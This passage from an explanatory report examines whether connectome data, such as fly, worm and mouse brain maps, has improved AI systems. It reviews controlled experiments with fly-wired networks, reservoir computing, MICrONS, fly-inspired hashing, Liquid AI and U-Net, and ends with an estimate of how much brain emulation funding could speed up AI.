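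Others are similarly cautious about the human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says an emulation will come eventually but is probably a few decades away. Forrest Collman, who leads the institute's mouse project, told The New York Times (2025) that a human map feels "outside the range of what is possible" and will not come soon.

If AI systems surpassed human researchers and took over the work, a human emulation could come sooner, but the LessWrong essay estimates that it would still take at least six months and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, tissue takes weeks to process, and researchers would want to test the whole procedure on a mouse before destroying a human brain. Schons is also sceptical that AI would shorten the schedule dramatically, because so many steps involve handling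 tissue.

Scanning is probably the largest expense in emulating a human brain, but it is a problem of scale. The methods work on small samples, and their cost per cubic millimetre is falling. Computing looks easier still, unless an emulation needs far more detail than current models have. Neural modelling is the hardest requirement, particularly the rules for lasting changes in the brain, because researchers can't watch those changes across a living mammal's brain and don't know how many measurements they would need. A mouse connectome could therefore be finished in the 2030s and still produce only a frozen emulation, one that can't undergo those lasting changes.

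## Does biological wiring help artificial networks learn?

An engineer who only wants a better learning system can copy the wiring from a connectome and let training set the strength of each connection. This is worth doing only if a network wired like a brain learns faster or better than one wired some other way. In *Connectomes inform function*, Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2025) describe this question as still debated. Experiments with fly wiring in 2026 have given conflicting results, largely because the teams compared it with different alternatives.

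### Why the test needs a null model

Many kinds of network can learn the same task, so a connectome-based network needs to be compared with a null model trained in the same way. The conclusions this comparison supports depend on which properties of the wiring the null model keeps.

The simplest null model is a random graph with the same number of neurons and connections. Almost every neuron in such a graph has close to the average number of partners, but a few neurons in the fly, such as CT1, connect to thousands. If the fly's network performs better than the random graph, these hubs alone could explain the difference, and an engineer could add hubs to any network without a connectome.

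Degree-preserving rewiring rules out that explanation. A program picks two connections at random and exchanges their targets:

a→b and c→d become a→d and c→b

Each swap exchanges the targets of two connections, so every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. The program rejects a swap if it would duplicate an existing connection or link a neuron to itself. After enough swaps, each neuron has almost none of its original partners.

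Swaps also change things that the counts don't measure. If b also connects back to a, the swap stops the two from passing activity back and forth. If a detects smells and d commands the legs, the swap creates a direct route from smell to movement that the animal does not have. Both effects complicate the experiments with fly wiring.

### Fly wiring that learned to add

The best evidence that fly wiring helps came in October 2026. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, built an artificial network with the 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections of MaleCNS. Each connection has one weight, which starts as a random number and changes with training. The network ignores synapse counts and neurotransmitters, so all it takes from the fly is which neurons connect to which. At each step, it updates the neurons' activity h:

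h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + 0.5 tanh(u(t) + W h(t))

W holds the weights and u is the input from the task. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1. Half of a neuron's activity carries over from the previous step, and the rest depends on its inputs.

The first task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. Of the 5,151 such problems, the team used 3,584 to train the network and 792 others to test it. They kept pairs like 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same set, so the network could not answer a test problem by memorizing its reverse during training. The digits activated fixed groups of neurons, and after 64 steps the program read the answer from 101 other groups, one for each possible sum.

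| Wiring | Training runs | Correct answers, range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 4 | 78.79% to 99.12% | 92.77% |
| Rewired (three graphs) | 8 | 63.64% to 72.47% | 67.93% |

Every run with the fly's wiring beat every run with rewired connections. The rewired networks still learned a good deal. Their answers were off by an average of 0.40, counting correct answers as zero, so a typical wrong answer was only one or two away from the right one.

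In the second task, the network had to match simulated sensations to descriptions in words. The sensations came from two places on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure followed by weak movement, and entered through 2,837 neurons that carry such signals in the animal. Each test used a scene and its reverse, with descriptions that differed in what happened first. The network got credit only if both correct matches scored higher than both incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Averaged across four ways of choosing which neurons receive and produce words, the fly's wiring succeeded 61.59% of the time and rewired networks 44.17%.

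Cho and colleagues trained 20 differently rewired networks for one of the four arrangements. These networks scored between 36.98% and 58.85%, while the fly's wiring scored 71.35%. This is encouraging, but if the fly's wiring were no better than the rest, it would still rank first about once in 21 tries. The team had also developed its training settings on this arrangement. In the main comparison, the fly's wiring led the four rewired networks by 26 percentage points on this arrangement and by 12 to 16 points on the other three. The language network also learned some features of the scenes much better than others. In a separate test that changed one feature at a time, it chose the right descriptions 59% of the time when the duration changed, but only 4% of the time when the speed changed.

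All of these results come from the wiring of one fly, and they don't show which feature of the wiring helped. In the fly, 29.9% of connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired graphs. The average route from the leg sensors to the output neurons is also longer in the fly, at 2.55 connections compared with 1.38 after rewiring. Two-way connections let activity circulate, which might help a network retain the first number or the first sensation until it is needed. If that is the reason, an engineer could get the same benefit by adding two-way connections to a random graph. The connectome would then have contributed one useful statistic, the share of two-way connections, and its other details would not matter for these tasks.

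Cho and colleagues also trained a conventional network with about the same number of weights, in which every unit connects to every other. It scored only 8.72% on the language task. But because each unit had so many connections, the network had just 5,058 units, about a thirtieth as many as the fly network. The comparison therefore measures the difference between dense and sparse networks more than the effect of the fly's particular wiring.

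### An advantage that disappeared

Six months earlier, an experiment with a model of the fly's visual system had suggested the opposite. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained the motion-detecting model of Lappalainen and colleagues to report the direction of a moving edge. The connectome at first seemed to have a large advantage, with an error of 0.514 after five training updates, compared with 0.698 for a random graph.

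Both networks, however, had started from values that earlier training had fitted to the connectome, which gave it a head start. Dhiman removed this advantage by starting both from the same untrained values, and then replaced the random graph with a degree-preserving one. The table shows how much higher the control's error was, so a positive number favours the connectome:

| Starting values | Control | After 5 updates | After 10 updates |
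|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the connectome | Random graph | 0.1841 | 0.0583 |
| Untrained | Random graph | −0.0020 | −0.0020 |
| Untrained | Degree-preserving graph | 0.0003 | −0.0018 |

The gap disappeared when the networks were given fair starting values. Five rewired graphs, each trained from three starting points, gave the same result. The fly's network had also seemed to need less activity to do the task, but most of that difference disappeared with fair starting values, and the rest disappeared in the comparison with the degree-preserving graph.

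This is a convincing warning about unfair starting values, which Cho and colleagues avoided by using random ones. It is much weaker evidence that fly wiring does not help. Ten updates show only how a network begins to learn, whereas the addition networks could go through their training problems up to 100 times. The degree-preserving graphs were also still quite similar to the fly's wiring. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections, or about 0.17 per connection. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two thirds of the original connections were still in place. Cho and colleagues made five swaps per connection, which left about 0.6% of the original connections in place.

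Too few swaps can't be the whole explanation, because the random graph kept hardly any of the fly's connections and still matched the connectome once the starting values were fair. The short training could explain both results. Another possible explanation is that training could adjust only 734 values in the visual network, many of them shared by thousands of connections, while the addition network had a separate weight for each connection. Training the visual networks to the end, with more thorough rewiring, would show which explanation is right.

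### Shortcuts from smell to movement

A null model can also do too well at a task for reasons that have little to do with whether biological wiring helps networks learn. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found this while evolving simulated flies that search for food by smell. Each fly's brain is a compressed version of FlyWire, with 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 of the mushroom body's main neurons. In every generation the fitter flies reproduce with random mutations, and fitness depends on food eaten, poison avoided and time survived. After 600 generations, populations that started with randomised wiring were ahead of those that started with the connectome.

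The reason turned out to be the kind of shortcut in the swap example. In the connectome, only two of 14,989 connections run directly from a smell-sensing group to a group of descending neurons. Standard rewiring creates many more. Park therefore made new controls that keep every connection leaving a sensory group or entering a descending group, and shuffle only the interior:

| Wiring | Smell output going straight to descending neurons | Connectome's final fitness minus the control's |
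|---|---|---|
| Connectome | 0.012% | |
| Targets shuffled | 10.7% | −0.22 |
| Degree-preserving | 10.6% | −0.20 |
| Targets shuffled, interior only | 0.011% | −0.07 |
| Degree-preserving, interior only | 0.010% | +0.002 |

Once the controls had no extra shortcuts, the difference was within the 0.10 margin Park treated as negligible. The measured interior wiring gave no detectable advantage over shuffled interior wiring. The standard controls outperformed the connectome only late in evolution. Park's main measure, chosen in advance, was the average over the whole run, and no control differed clearly from the connectome on it.

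Park then added shortcuts to the connectome itself, which raised its fitness by 0.44 and did so in all ten repetitions. In another experiment, average fitness rose from 2.37 with the original wiring to 2.93 when 10% of smell output went directly to descending neurons. Smaller percentages gave smaller gains. Rearranging the same number of connections at the sensory and motor ends without creating shortcuts changed fitness by only 0.007. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the shortcuts caused the difference.

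The simulated world suited such reflexes. A real fly uses its mushroom body to learn to associate particular smells with food. None of the evolved flies learned to do this during their lives, so the interior circuits may have had little chance to be useful. Evolution by mutation also differs from the training that Cho and colleagues used. In an earlier version of Park's model, mutations changed the weights only slightly, and evolution relied far more on general settings such as how strongly neurons respond.

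Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) found a similar effect involving the distance between connected neurons in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*. They fed images through a model of the fly's eye into the FlyWire network, let activity spread for three steps, and read the answer from the mushroom body. The fly's wiring distinguished circles from stars 64% of the time, while networks with freely shuffled targets did so 70% of the time. Shuffling creates many long connections, so nearly every neuron in those networks was active by the second step.

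When the controls also had to match the fly's range of connection lengths, the fly's wiring performed slightly better, both on shapes and on judging which colour had more dots. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the connectome is efficient for its wiring cost. That depends on how cost is defined, because one of their controls had the same total length of wiring as the fly, in fewer but longer connections, and still beat the connectome. Saving wire also matters more to an animal, which has to grow and feed its axons, than to an engineer running a program on ordinary chips.

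Shortcuts do not explain the fly wiring's success on the language task. The rewired networks did worse even though their routes to the output neurons were shorter from the leg sensors and about the same length from the neurons that received words. Shortcuts may have mattered less on this task partly because the network had more time. Quick routes help when a network has three steps to respond, but the language network had eight steps to take in each sensation and four more for every word.

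### Walking and robots

Fly wiring also worked well for controlling a fly's body. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the FlyWire connectome as the core of a controller called FlyGM. Sensory information enters through the brain's input neurons and spreads through the fixed connections, and a trained network turns the output neurons' activity into movements. Training also adjusts how each neuron responds. The controller first learned to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already control walking, then improved through reinforcement learning.

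The team measured how far the simulated fly's heading strayed from the target. They trained a degree-preserving graph, a random graph and a conventional layered network in the same way. FlyGM's connections carried synapse counts and signs, while those in the other graphs all had the same strength, so part of its lead could have come from this extra information. A version of FlyGM with equal connections makes the comparison fairer:

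| Controller | Heading error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Heading error in the sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96° | 8.29° |
| Fly wiring, equal connections | 4.91° | 11.00° |
| Degree-preserving graph, equal connections | 7.84° | 13.55° |
| Random graph, equal connections | 12.11° | 125.36° |
| Conventional layered network | 6.76° | 13.90° |

In the sharpest turn, the fly graph's lead over the rewired graph falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6 in the fair comparison. The lead is proportionally larger when the fly walks straight. But the rewired graph did not keep the fly's sensory and motor boundary, so it is hard to know whether the lead comes from the interior wiring or from the routes at that boundary.

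FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, but the feeding model of Shiu and colleagues made correct predictions only when glutamate was inhibitory. Training can evidently compensate for this kind of error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that FlyGM computes each step more slowly and uses more memory than a conventional controller, even though the conventional network in their comparison had more trainable values. On a robot with a small onboard computer, these drawbacks could outweigh a few degrees of accuracy.

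Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026), in *FlyCNS*, borrowed much less from the fly. They simulated a real design for a four-legged robot and limited how much information its legs could exchange with a central coordinator. From the female fly's brain and nerve cord, they calculated that about 55% of the messages should travel up to the coordinator and 45% down to the legs, and they set up the training to slightly favor this split. Under the tightest limit, the robot followed commands far better than two alternatives, scoring 0.88 on one test compared with 0.44 and 0.55.

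It is hard to credit the fly for this. The trained robot sent only 42% to 44% of its messages upward under that limit, so its split had shifted from the fly's to the opposite one. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same system with a different ratio, such as 50 to 50, which would have shown whether the connectome's ratio contributed anything.

### Networks whose wiring never changes

Some researchers keep both the wiring and the weights of a connectome fixed. They use it as a reservoir, a network that turns an input into a complicated pattern of activity, and train only the connections that read out the answer. This training takes little compute and can't change the connectome to suit the task.

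Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, built a network from the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They trained the inputs as well as the outputs. The network recognised 98% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, and 58% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a harder test. A simple network with a fixed random middle layer scored 97% and 52%. Unlike the larva's brain, this control has no feedback between its neurons, and the team did not test a rewired larval brain. Feedback in general, rather than the larva's particular wiring, could therefore explain the difference.

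Two other results from Yu and colleagues suggest that the exact biology mattered little. With few training examples, the network recognised images better when they entered through 26 neurons that sense respiration than through 29 visual neurons. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose when they enlarged the brain up to fivefold with artificial neurons, drawing the new connections at random from the original's broad statistics. At five times the size, the measured wiring covers only one twenty-fifth of the possible pairs of neurons.

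The chess results are even harder to interpret. The system using the larval brain's wiring solved 91.7% of a set of puzzles, more than a larger transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. But a trained image-processing network read the board first, and a conventional search program looked six moves ahead before choosing. Without the search, the system still beat a transformer of its own size, but nobody knows how it would have done with shuffled wiring.

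Robustness may be a more promising advantage than accuracy. McAllister, Houghton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function*, compared reservoirs based on fly wiring with equally sparse random ones. According to Cho and colleagues' summary, the two kinds generally performed about equally well, but the fly-based reservoirs did better relative to their total connection strength and coped better with losing neurons or with changes in their settings. Matching sparsity is a weaker control than matching each neuron's number of partners, so hubs could still be responsible for these advantages.

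The worm's wiring seems to give similar stability. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, ran a 297-neuron reservoir with 96 combinations of settings. Its performance varied relatively little, but altered versions that performed better also tended to be more sensitive to the settings. Much of this could come from a routine step in preparing the networks. Researchers usually rescale a reservoir's weights so that its spectral radius, which governs how strongly activity feeds back on itself, reaches a chosen target:

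new weights = old weights × (target radius / original radius)

If the target spectral radius is 0.95 and the worm's matrix starts at 19, rescaling shrinks all its weights to a twentieth of their original size. If shuffling lowers the starting radius to 9.5, the shuffled network's weights shrink only to a tenth and end up twice as strong as the worm's. Churchland and colleagues found that the trade-off between performance and stability closely followed the radius before rescaling. The reservoirs may therefore differ because of the strength of their weights as well as their arrangement.

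Evolution did not tune these networks for engineers' tests. Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*, kept the worm's wiring but searched for better weights. The network's score for remembering recent inputs rose from 1.39 to 23.91. One of the search methods was also run from random weights, and after 1,000 trials it had done no better than the original biological weights. This suggests that the biological weights are a useful starting point for a short search. The comparison did not test the value of the wiring, because every network had the same connections.

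### How small the tasks are

These tasks are very easy by the standards of AI in 2026. Ordinary language models write long programs and prove new theorems, while the fly-based language network chose between descriptions built from a 100-word vocabulary. It trained on four million words and symbols, while large language models train on trillions. Cho and colleagues used one graphics card per run, so their experiment is easy to repeat, but companies build AI systems under very different conditions.

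The same gap appears in vision. In *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18, a small and fairly old image network, to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for the network based on the larval brain. Their own design, FlyVision, reached 78%. It borrows features of the fly's visual system, such as separate pathways for light and dark, without copying its individual connections.

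Li and colleagues also tested FlyVision on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that is much closer to practical use. A version with 3.7 million trainable values classified 66% of images correctly, compared with 69% for ResNet18, which has 11.7 million. Having fewer values saves memory, but FlyVision did about four times as many calculations per image. At classifying chest X-rays, FlyVision scored 92.8% and ResNet18 scored 91.6%. Comparing FlyVision with ResNet18 can show whether the design is useful, but not whether the features taken from the fly are the reason.

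An advantage on small tasks may not carry over to large ones. Helpful wiring matters most when a network has few examples to learn from, because it makes some solutions easier to find. With enough data, a less specialised network can often learn the same structure from the data. Nobody has trained fly-wired and rewired networks on increasing amounts of data to see whether the performance gap closes.

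### A decisive test

A better experiment would give every network the same starting values, inputs, outputs and amount of training, and put equal effort into tuning each one. It would also test the networks both with the same spectral radius and with the same weight strength, because matching one can leave the other different.

They would then compare the connectome with a series of increasingly similar controls. Cho and colleagues suggest some of these, Park supplies another, and the whole-nervous-system simulations of Muñoz Arias have already used shuffling within cell types:

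| What the control keeps | What could explain a remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Two-way connections, route lengths, cell types or exact partners |
| The same, plus the share of two-way connections | Route lengths, cell types or exact partners |
| The same, plus all sensory outputs and motor inputs | The arrangement of the interior |
| The same, plus which cell types connect | The exact partners of individual neurons |

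The row at which the fly's advantage disappears would show how much of the connectome an engineer needs. If it disappears at the second row, a single percentage is enough. If it disappears at the fourth, a table of cell types would be enough. Engineers would have a reason to copy the complete map neuron by neuron only if the advantage remained in all four rows.

Each row needs many rewired graphs. With 99, the connectome would have only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first by luck. Repeating the tests with the maps of the two female flies could show whether the result holds beyond one male. The researchers should choose the tasks before seeing any results. Some tasks should require quick reactions and others memory, because the shortcuts that helped Park's flies find food did not put rewired networks ahead at matching sensations to descriptions.

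Showing a practical advantage would also require a comparison with a well-tuned conventional network given the same computing budget. FlyGM and FlyVision can each match or beat a conventional network on some measures, but FlyGM takes longer per step, and FlyVision needs about four times as many calculations on ImageNet. A conventional network might catch up if it used that extra computing for more training or a larger model.

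## Has connectome data changed how AI systems are built?

The networks that learned to add and to walk using fly wiring were small research experiments. Developers of widely used AI systems have so far taken very little from connectomes. The clearest contribution came from work on software for tracing neurons, and it didn't depend on what the tracing revealed about brains.

### A $100 million attempt

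IARPA funded the most direct attempt to turn brain maps into better AI. Its *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* says the programme sought to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The mouse dataset was meant to serve that goal. The call for proposals, circulated as *New funding opportunity*, sought close to human ability at three tasks: one-shot learning (recognising a category from a single example), unsupervised clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups) and scene parsing (working out what is where in an image). IARPA committed $100 million and recruited three teams, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

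The results IARPA now lists are narrower. IARPA's *MICrONS* reports a mid-2019 proof of concept in which a neuroscience-informed algorithm beat the state of the art. It also reports that the final algorithms handled noise in difficult images better. It does not list one-shot learning or clustering among the achievements.

The proof of concept was probably the IARPA-funded method in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), since the date and description both fit. The method used recordings of neural activity but no wiring data. The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. Because single responses are noisy, they trained a small network to predict each neuron's response and used the predictions instead. They then calculated how similar the predicted responses were for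 every pair of photographs.

Next they trained the image classifier ResNet18 to reduce two errors at once:

total error = classification error + α × similarity error

The similarity error is large when two photographs that produced similar activity in the mice produce different activity in the classifier, or the reverse. The number α sets how much this error counts. On the noisiest images, the classifier trained this way was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for the same classifier trained without the mouse data.

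Two comparisons make this less impressive. The team also measured how much an attacker must change an image to fool each classifier. The median was 0.0025 for the ordinary classifier, 0.0030 for one trained on a shuffled version of the mouse similarities, and 0.0034 for one trained on the real ones, so shuffled data gave more than half of the gain. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it, reached 0.029, over eight times the figure for the real mouse data. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and works poorly against kinds of attack it did not include.

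Other researchers took up the idea. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) applied a related method to recordings from monkeys and tested it on 14 kinds of image corruption. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), which also used monkey recordings, found that shuffled data improved accuracy as much as real data did, but the real data protected better against attacks.

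Several of the original researchers later found a simpler explanation for the effect, which they published in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023). They made hybrid images that combined the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another. The mouse-trained classifier relied on the coarse shapes more often than an ordinary one did. Mice see poorly, and their visual neurons respond best to broad patterns, so the classifier had learned to ignore fine detail, where much of the noise is. The team then put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary classifier, which made it about as robust as several methods that engineers had designed to improve robustness.

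Blurring does not explain all of the results. The preference for coarse shapes was much weaker in the classifier trained with monkey data, and blurring accounted for less of the robustness on ImageNet's larger photographs. Still, an engineer can get most of the benefit of the mouse recordings from blurring alone.

None of this work tested whether the wiring was useful, and the completed map came out only in 2025, years after these results. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, has kept working on the question and co-wrote the study in which Yu and colleagues used a fly larva's wiring to recognise images and solve chess puzzles.

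### Hashing with a fly's sense of smell

The best-known algorithm taken from an insect brain is for similarity search. A program that looks for similar pictures among a billion cannot compare every pair, so it gives each picture a short code and compares the codes. Locality-sensitive hashing tends to give similar items similar codes. It usually makes each code by randomly combining an item's many numbers into fewer numbers.

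Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, noticed that the fly's smell circuit does something similar but expands the data first. A smell activates about 50 types of input neuron, which pass their signals to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. The algorithm copies three steps:

1. Rescale the inputs so that a strong smell and a weak one have the same average activity.
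2. Let each Kenyon cell add up about six inputs, chosen at random.
3. Keep the most active 5% of Kenyon cells and silence the rest, as the inhibitory neuron APL does in the fly. The cells that remain active are the code.

A version with four inputs and six Kenyon cells shows why this works. Each cell adds up two inputs, and the two most active cells (in bold) form the code. Smells A and B are similar to each other but different from C. All three have the same average, so the first step changes nothing.

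| Inputs the cell adds | Smell A (9, 1, 6, 2) | Smell B (8, 1, 6, 3) | Smell C (1, 8, 2, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1st and 3rd | **15** | **14** | 3 |
| 1st and 4th | **11** | **11** | 8 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 7 | 7 | **10** |
| 2nd and 4th | 3 | 4 | **15** |
| 3rd and 4th | 8 | 9 | 9 |

A and B get the same code, and C's code shares no cells with it. On standard image and word datasets, Dasgupta and colleagues found that the fly's method identified an item's nearest neighbours more accurately than conventional hashing, especially when the codes were short.

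Two later methods build on the same circuit. In *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (2021), Liang, Ryali and colleagues replaced the random connections with learned ones and trained the network on text, so that words with similar meanings got similar codes. It performed about as well as some established methods of representing words and needed less computing. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2023) used the circuit to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it knew when it learns something new. Each input activates only a few Kenyon cells, and their model changes only the connections from those cells to the correct answer, so new learning rarely disturbs what the network learned before.

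Neuroscience did influence the hashing algorithm, but this didn't require a connectome. The main anatomical evidence came from Caron and colleagues (2013), who used dyes and light microscopes to trace the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no pattern in them. The algorithm's connections are random, so it doesn't need a list of the fly's actual ones. Zheng and colleagues (2022) later examined these inputs in electron microscope images of a whole fly brain and found that some types converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance predicts. By then the hashing algorithm was five years old and had worked without that detail.

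It has not become a standard tool either. Large search systems mostly use other methods, such as graphs that link each item to its neighbours, and current language models learn their word representations during ordinary training.

### From a worm's reflex to Liquid AI

Research on the worm's wiring led to a company. In 2018 Mathias Lechner, Radu Grosu and Ramin Hasani, at the Vienna University of Technology, simulated the reflex circuit that makes a worm wriggle away from a touch. As *Worm uploaded to a computer and trained to balance a pole* describes, they added no neurons and used reinforcement learning to adjust only the strengths of the connections until the circuit could keep a pole upright. Both tasks require a quick response to a disturbance. Standard controllers also balance poles well, so the result shows that the worm's circuit can do the task, but not whether it does so better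 than another small circuit.

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues then turned the behaviour of the worm's neurons into a general building block in *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2021). Each unit has a state x that follows this equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here τ is the unit's response time with no input, f is the strength of the current input, and A is the level towards which the input pushes the unit. Both terms contain f, so a stronger input also makes the unit respond faster. Its response time is τ / (1 + τf). If τ is one second, a unit with an input of 4 responds in a fifth of a second. The name "liquid" refers to this changing response time.

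In a related paper from 2020, the group used a controller of only 19 such units, fed by a conventional image network, to steer a car along a road. The units form four layers, ordered from sensory to motor as in the worm, but the program draws the individual connections at random. The designers therefore needed an account of how the worm's synapses work and a rough plan of its nervous system, for which the 1986 map was more than detailed enough.

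Hasani and Lechner later co-founded Liquid AI, whose name, according to the company's *Liquid Foundation Models*, "pays homage to our roots in dynamic and adaptive learning systems". Its language models have since moved away from such systems. For the second generation, LFM2, the company ran an automated search for the best design for phones and laptops. According to *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the search trained many candidate models, scored them on more than 50 tests, and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor. The candidates included a faster form of the liquid network and several designs unrelated to the worm.

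The search repeatedly selected a simpler design. Most layers of LFM2 are short convolutions, which combine each word or word fragment with the two before it and scale the result according to the input. A few layers use attention, which lets the model refer back to any earlier part of the text. The version with 2.6 billion trainable values has 22 convolution layers and eight attention layers. Adding more elaborate layers did not improve the scores, and it usually made the models slower or increased their memory use.

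The newer *LFM2.5-VL-3B* has the same split of 22 and eight layers. The scaling step lets the input control how a layer responds, which faintly resembles a liquid unit, but engineers had used such gates since the 1990s without drawing on worm research. Liquid AI announced a third generation, LFM3, on 27 October 2026, but its design can't be inferred from the earlier models.

The search is fairly good evidence because the company had a strong incentive to favor its own invention. But it applies only to language models on small devices, and a liquid unit could still be the better choice for the steering and control problems it was designed for.

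Connectome data does not appear to have shaped larger models either. Many recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, replace most of their full attention layers with linear attention. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 as examples, each with three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation for full attention but only doubles it for linear attention. Developers use linear attention to save computation and memory, although the fixed-size running memory in each linear layer may sound brain-like.

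The leading laboratories publish little about the architecture of their closed models, so outsiders cannot rule out that some use a circuit taken from connectome data. However, developers have built highly capable open models without one.

### What tracing neurons did for AI

AI has contributed far more to connectomics than connectomics has to AI. The Cambridge team took more than a decade to trace the worm's 302 neurons by hand. Proofreaders working on the male fly map got through roughly 3,800 neurons per person-year, because software had already done most of the tracing. Januszewski and Jain describe that map as the product of a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus.

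A few programs produced much of the progress. Januszewski and colleagues introduced flood-filling networks in 2018 and tested them on tissue from a zebra finch. The networks followed a neuron's branches for an average of 1.1 millimetres before making a mistake, about ten times further than earlier methods. PATHFINDER could now bring a similar improvement to proofreading, if its gains hold for a whole mouse brain.

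MICrONS, which set out to improve machine learning with brain maps, also contributed to this. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* names the programme as one of three sources of support without which the map of the adult fly brain might not exist, because it drove the development of tools for mapping circuits at scale. The programme thus did more to improve brain maps with machine learning than to achieve its original aim.

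Work on tracing neurons has also contributed to AI, by accident. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed a network called U-Net to outline cells and other structures in biomedical images. U-Net shrinks an image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again, while direct links carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. In one of its first tests, it beat the previous best entry in a public competition to find the boundaries between neurons, with just 30 electron microscope images of a fly larva's nerve cord for training.

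A few years later, developers of image generators needed a network that takes in a noisy picture and returns a cleaner one of the same size. U-Net suited this well, and early versions of Stable Diffusion and many similar systems used it, though newer ones tend to use transformers. Images made for connectomics therefore helped shape AI systems that millions of people have used. The images served as a hard practice problem, and U-Net's design does not imitate the neurons in them. Images of other tissue with fine boundaries might have worked just as well.

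### One day for $100 million

If brain research does speed up AI, the size of the effect matters to people who worry about the pace of AI. The 2026 essay that costed a human brain scan has an appendix that estimates, by multiplying two numbers, how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent an extra $100 million on brain emulation research.

The first is neuroscience's share of progress in AI, which the essay estimates at 3%. It sorts 20 major innovations by how much neuroscience contributed to them. Neuroscience contributed a lot to two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network. Five had a weak connection, and 13 had none, including transformers and diffusion models. Over the whole history of AI, the share might be 20%, but it has fallen to almost nothing in the last five years. The essay's most likely value for the future share is zero, and the 3% is an average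 that allows for higher values.

The second number is the project's share of the neuroscience that could matter to AI. If the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on that, $100 million is about 7% of one year's total. This gives:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021, and 0.0021 × 365 days = 0.8 days

The essay describes this saving as 0.8 days per year of waiting for advanced AI, but its reasoning implies a smaller one. A single payment of $100 million is 7% of one year's spending on relevant neuroscience, but only 0.7% of ten years' spending. A longer wait leaves more time to save but makes the project's share smaller, and the two effects cancel out. One payment therefore saves 0.8 days in total, and saving 0.8 days per year would require spending $100 million every year.

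The inputs are rough. The essay itself gives three different figures for annual spending on basic or relevant neuroscience, from $0.5 billion to as much as $4 billion. The table shows what happens to the answer when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Time saved by $100 million |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 0.8 days |
| The essay's lowest and highest values for both numbers | 0.2 to 4 days |
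| Relevant neuroscience costs $0.5 billion a year | 2.2 days |
| Relevant neuroscience costs $3 billion a year | 0.4 days |
| 20% chance per decade of a discovery worth five years | 2.6 days |
| The same, with emulation research ten times as likely as other neuroscience to make it | 26 days |

The last two rows concern the assumption most open to challenge, that neuroscience helps AI a little at a time. AI progress might instead stall for lack of one idea that researchers could most easily find in brains. In the essay's example, each decade has a 20% chance of such a discovery, which would bring advanced AI forward by five years. Neuroscience would then save an average of one year in ten, so 10% replaces 3%.

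The average of 2.6 days comes from a small chance of saving five years. If every dollar of relevant neuroscience is equally likely to produce the discovery, a $100 million project has about a 1 in 700 chance of making it, and otherwise saves no time. Someone who fears faster AI might reasonably care more about that small chance than about the average.

Emulation research also differs from average neuroscience. An emulation that can learn needs the brain's learning rules, which AI developers would most like to have, so the factor of ten in the last row may not be too high for a project that studies plasticity. Even the central estimate could be too high for a project that only builds faster microscopes, but the essay uses a single figure for both.

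The essay also argues from spending. By its figures, AI research and development costs $100 billion to $200 billion a year, about 50 times as much as the relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of the money, companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding more of it. But companies do neglect research that may take decades to pay off, as the essay concedes, so their budgets are better evidence about the next few years than about the long run.

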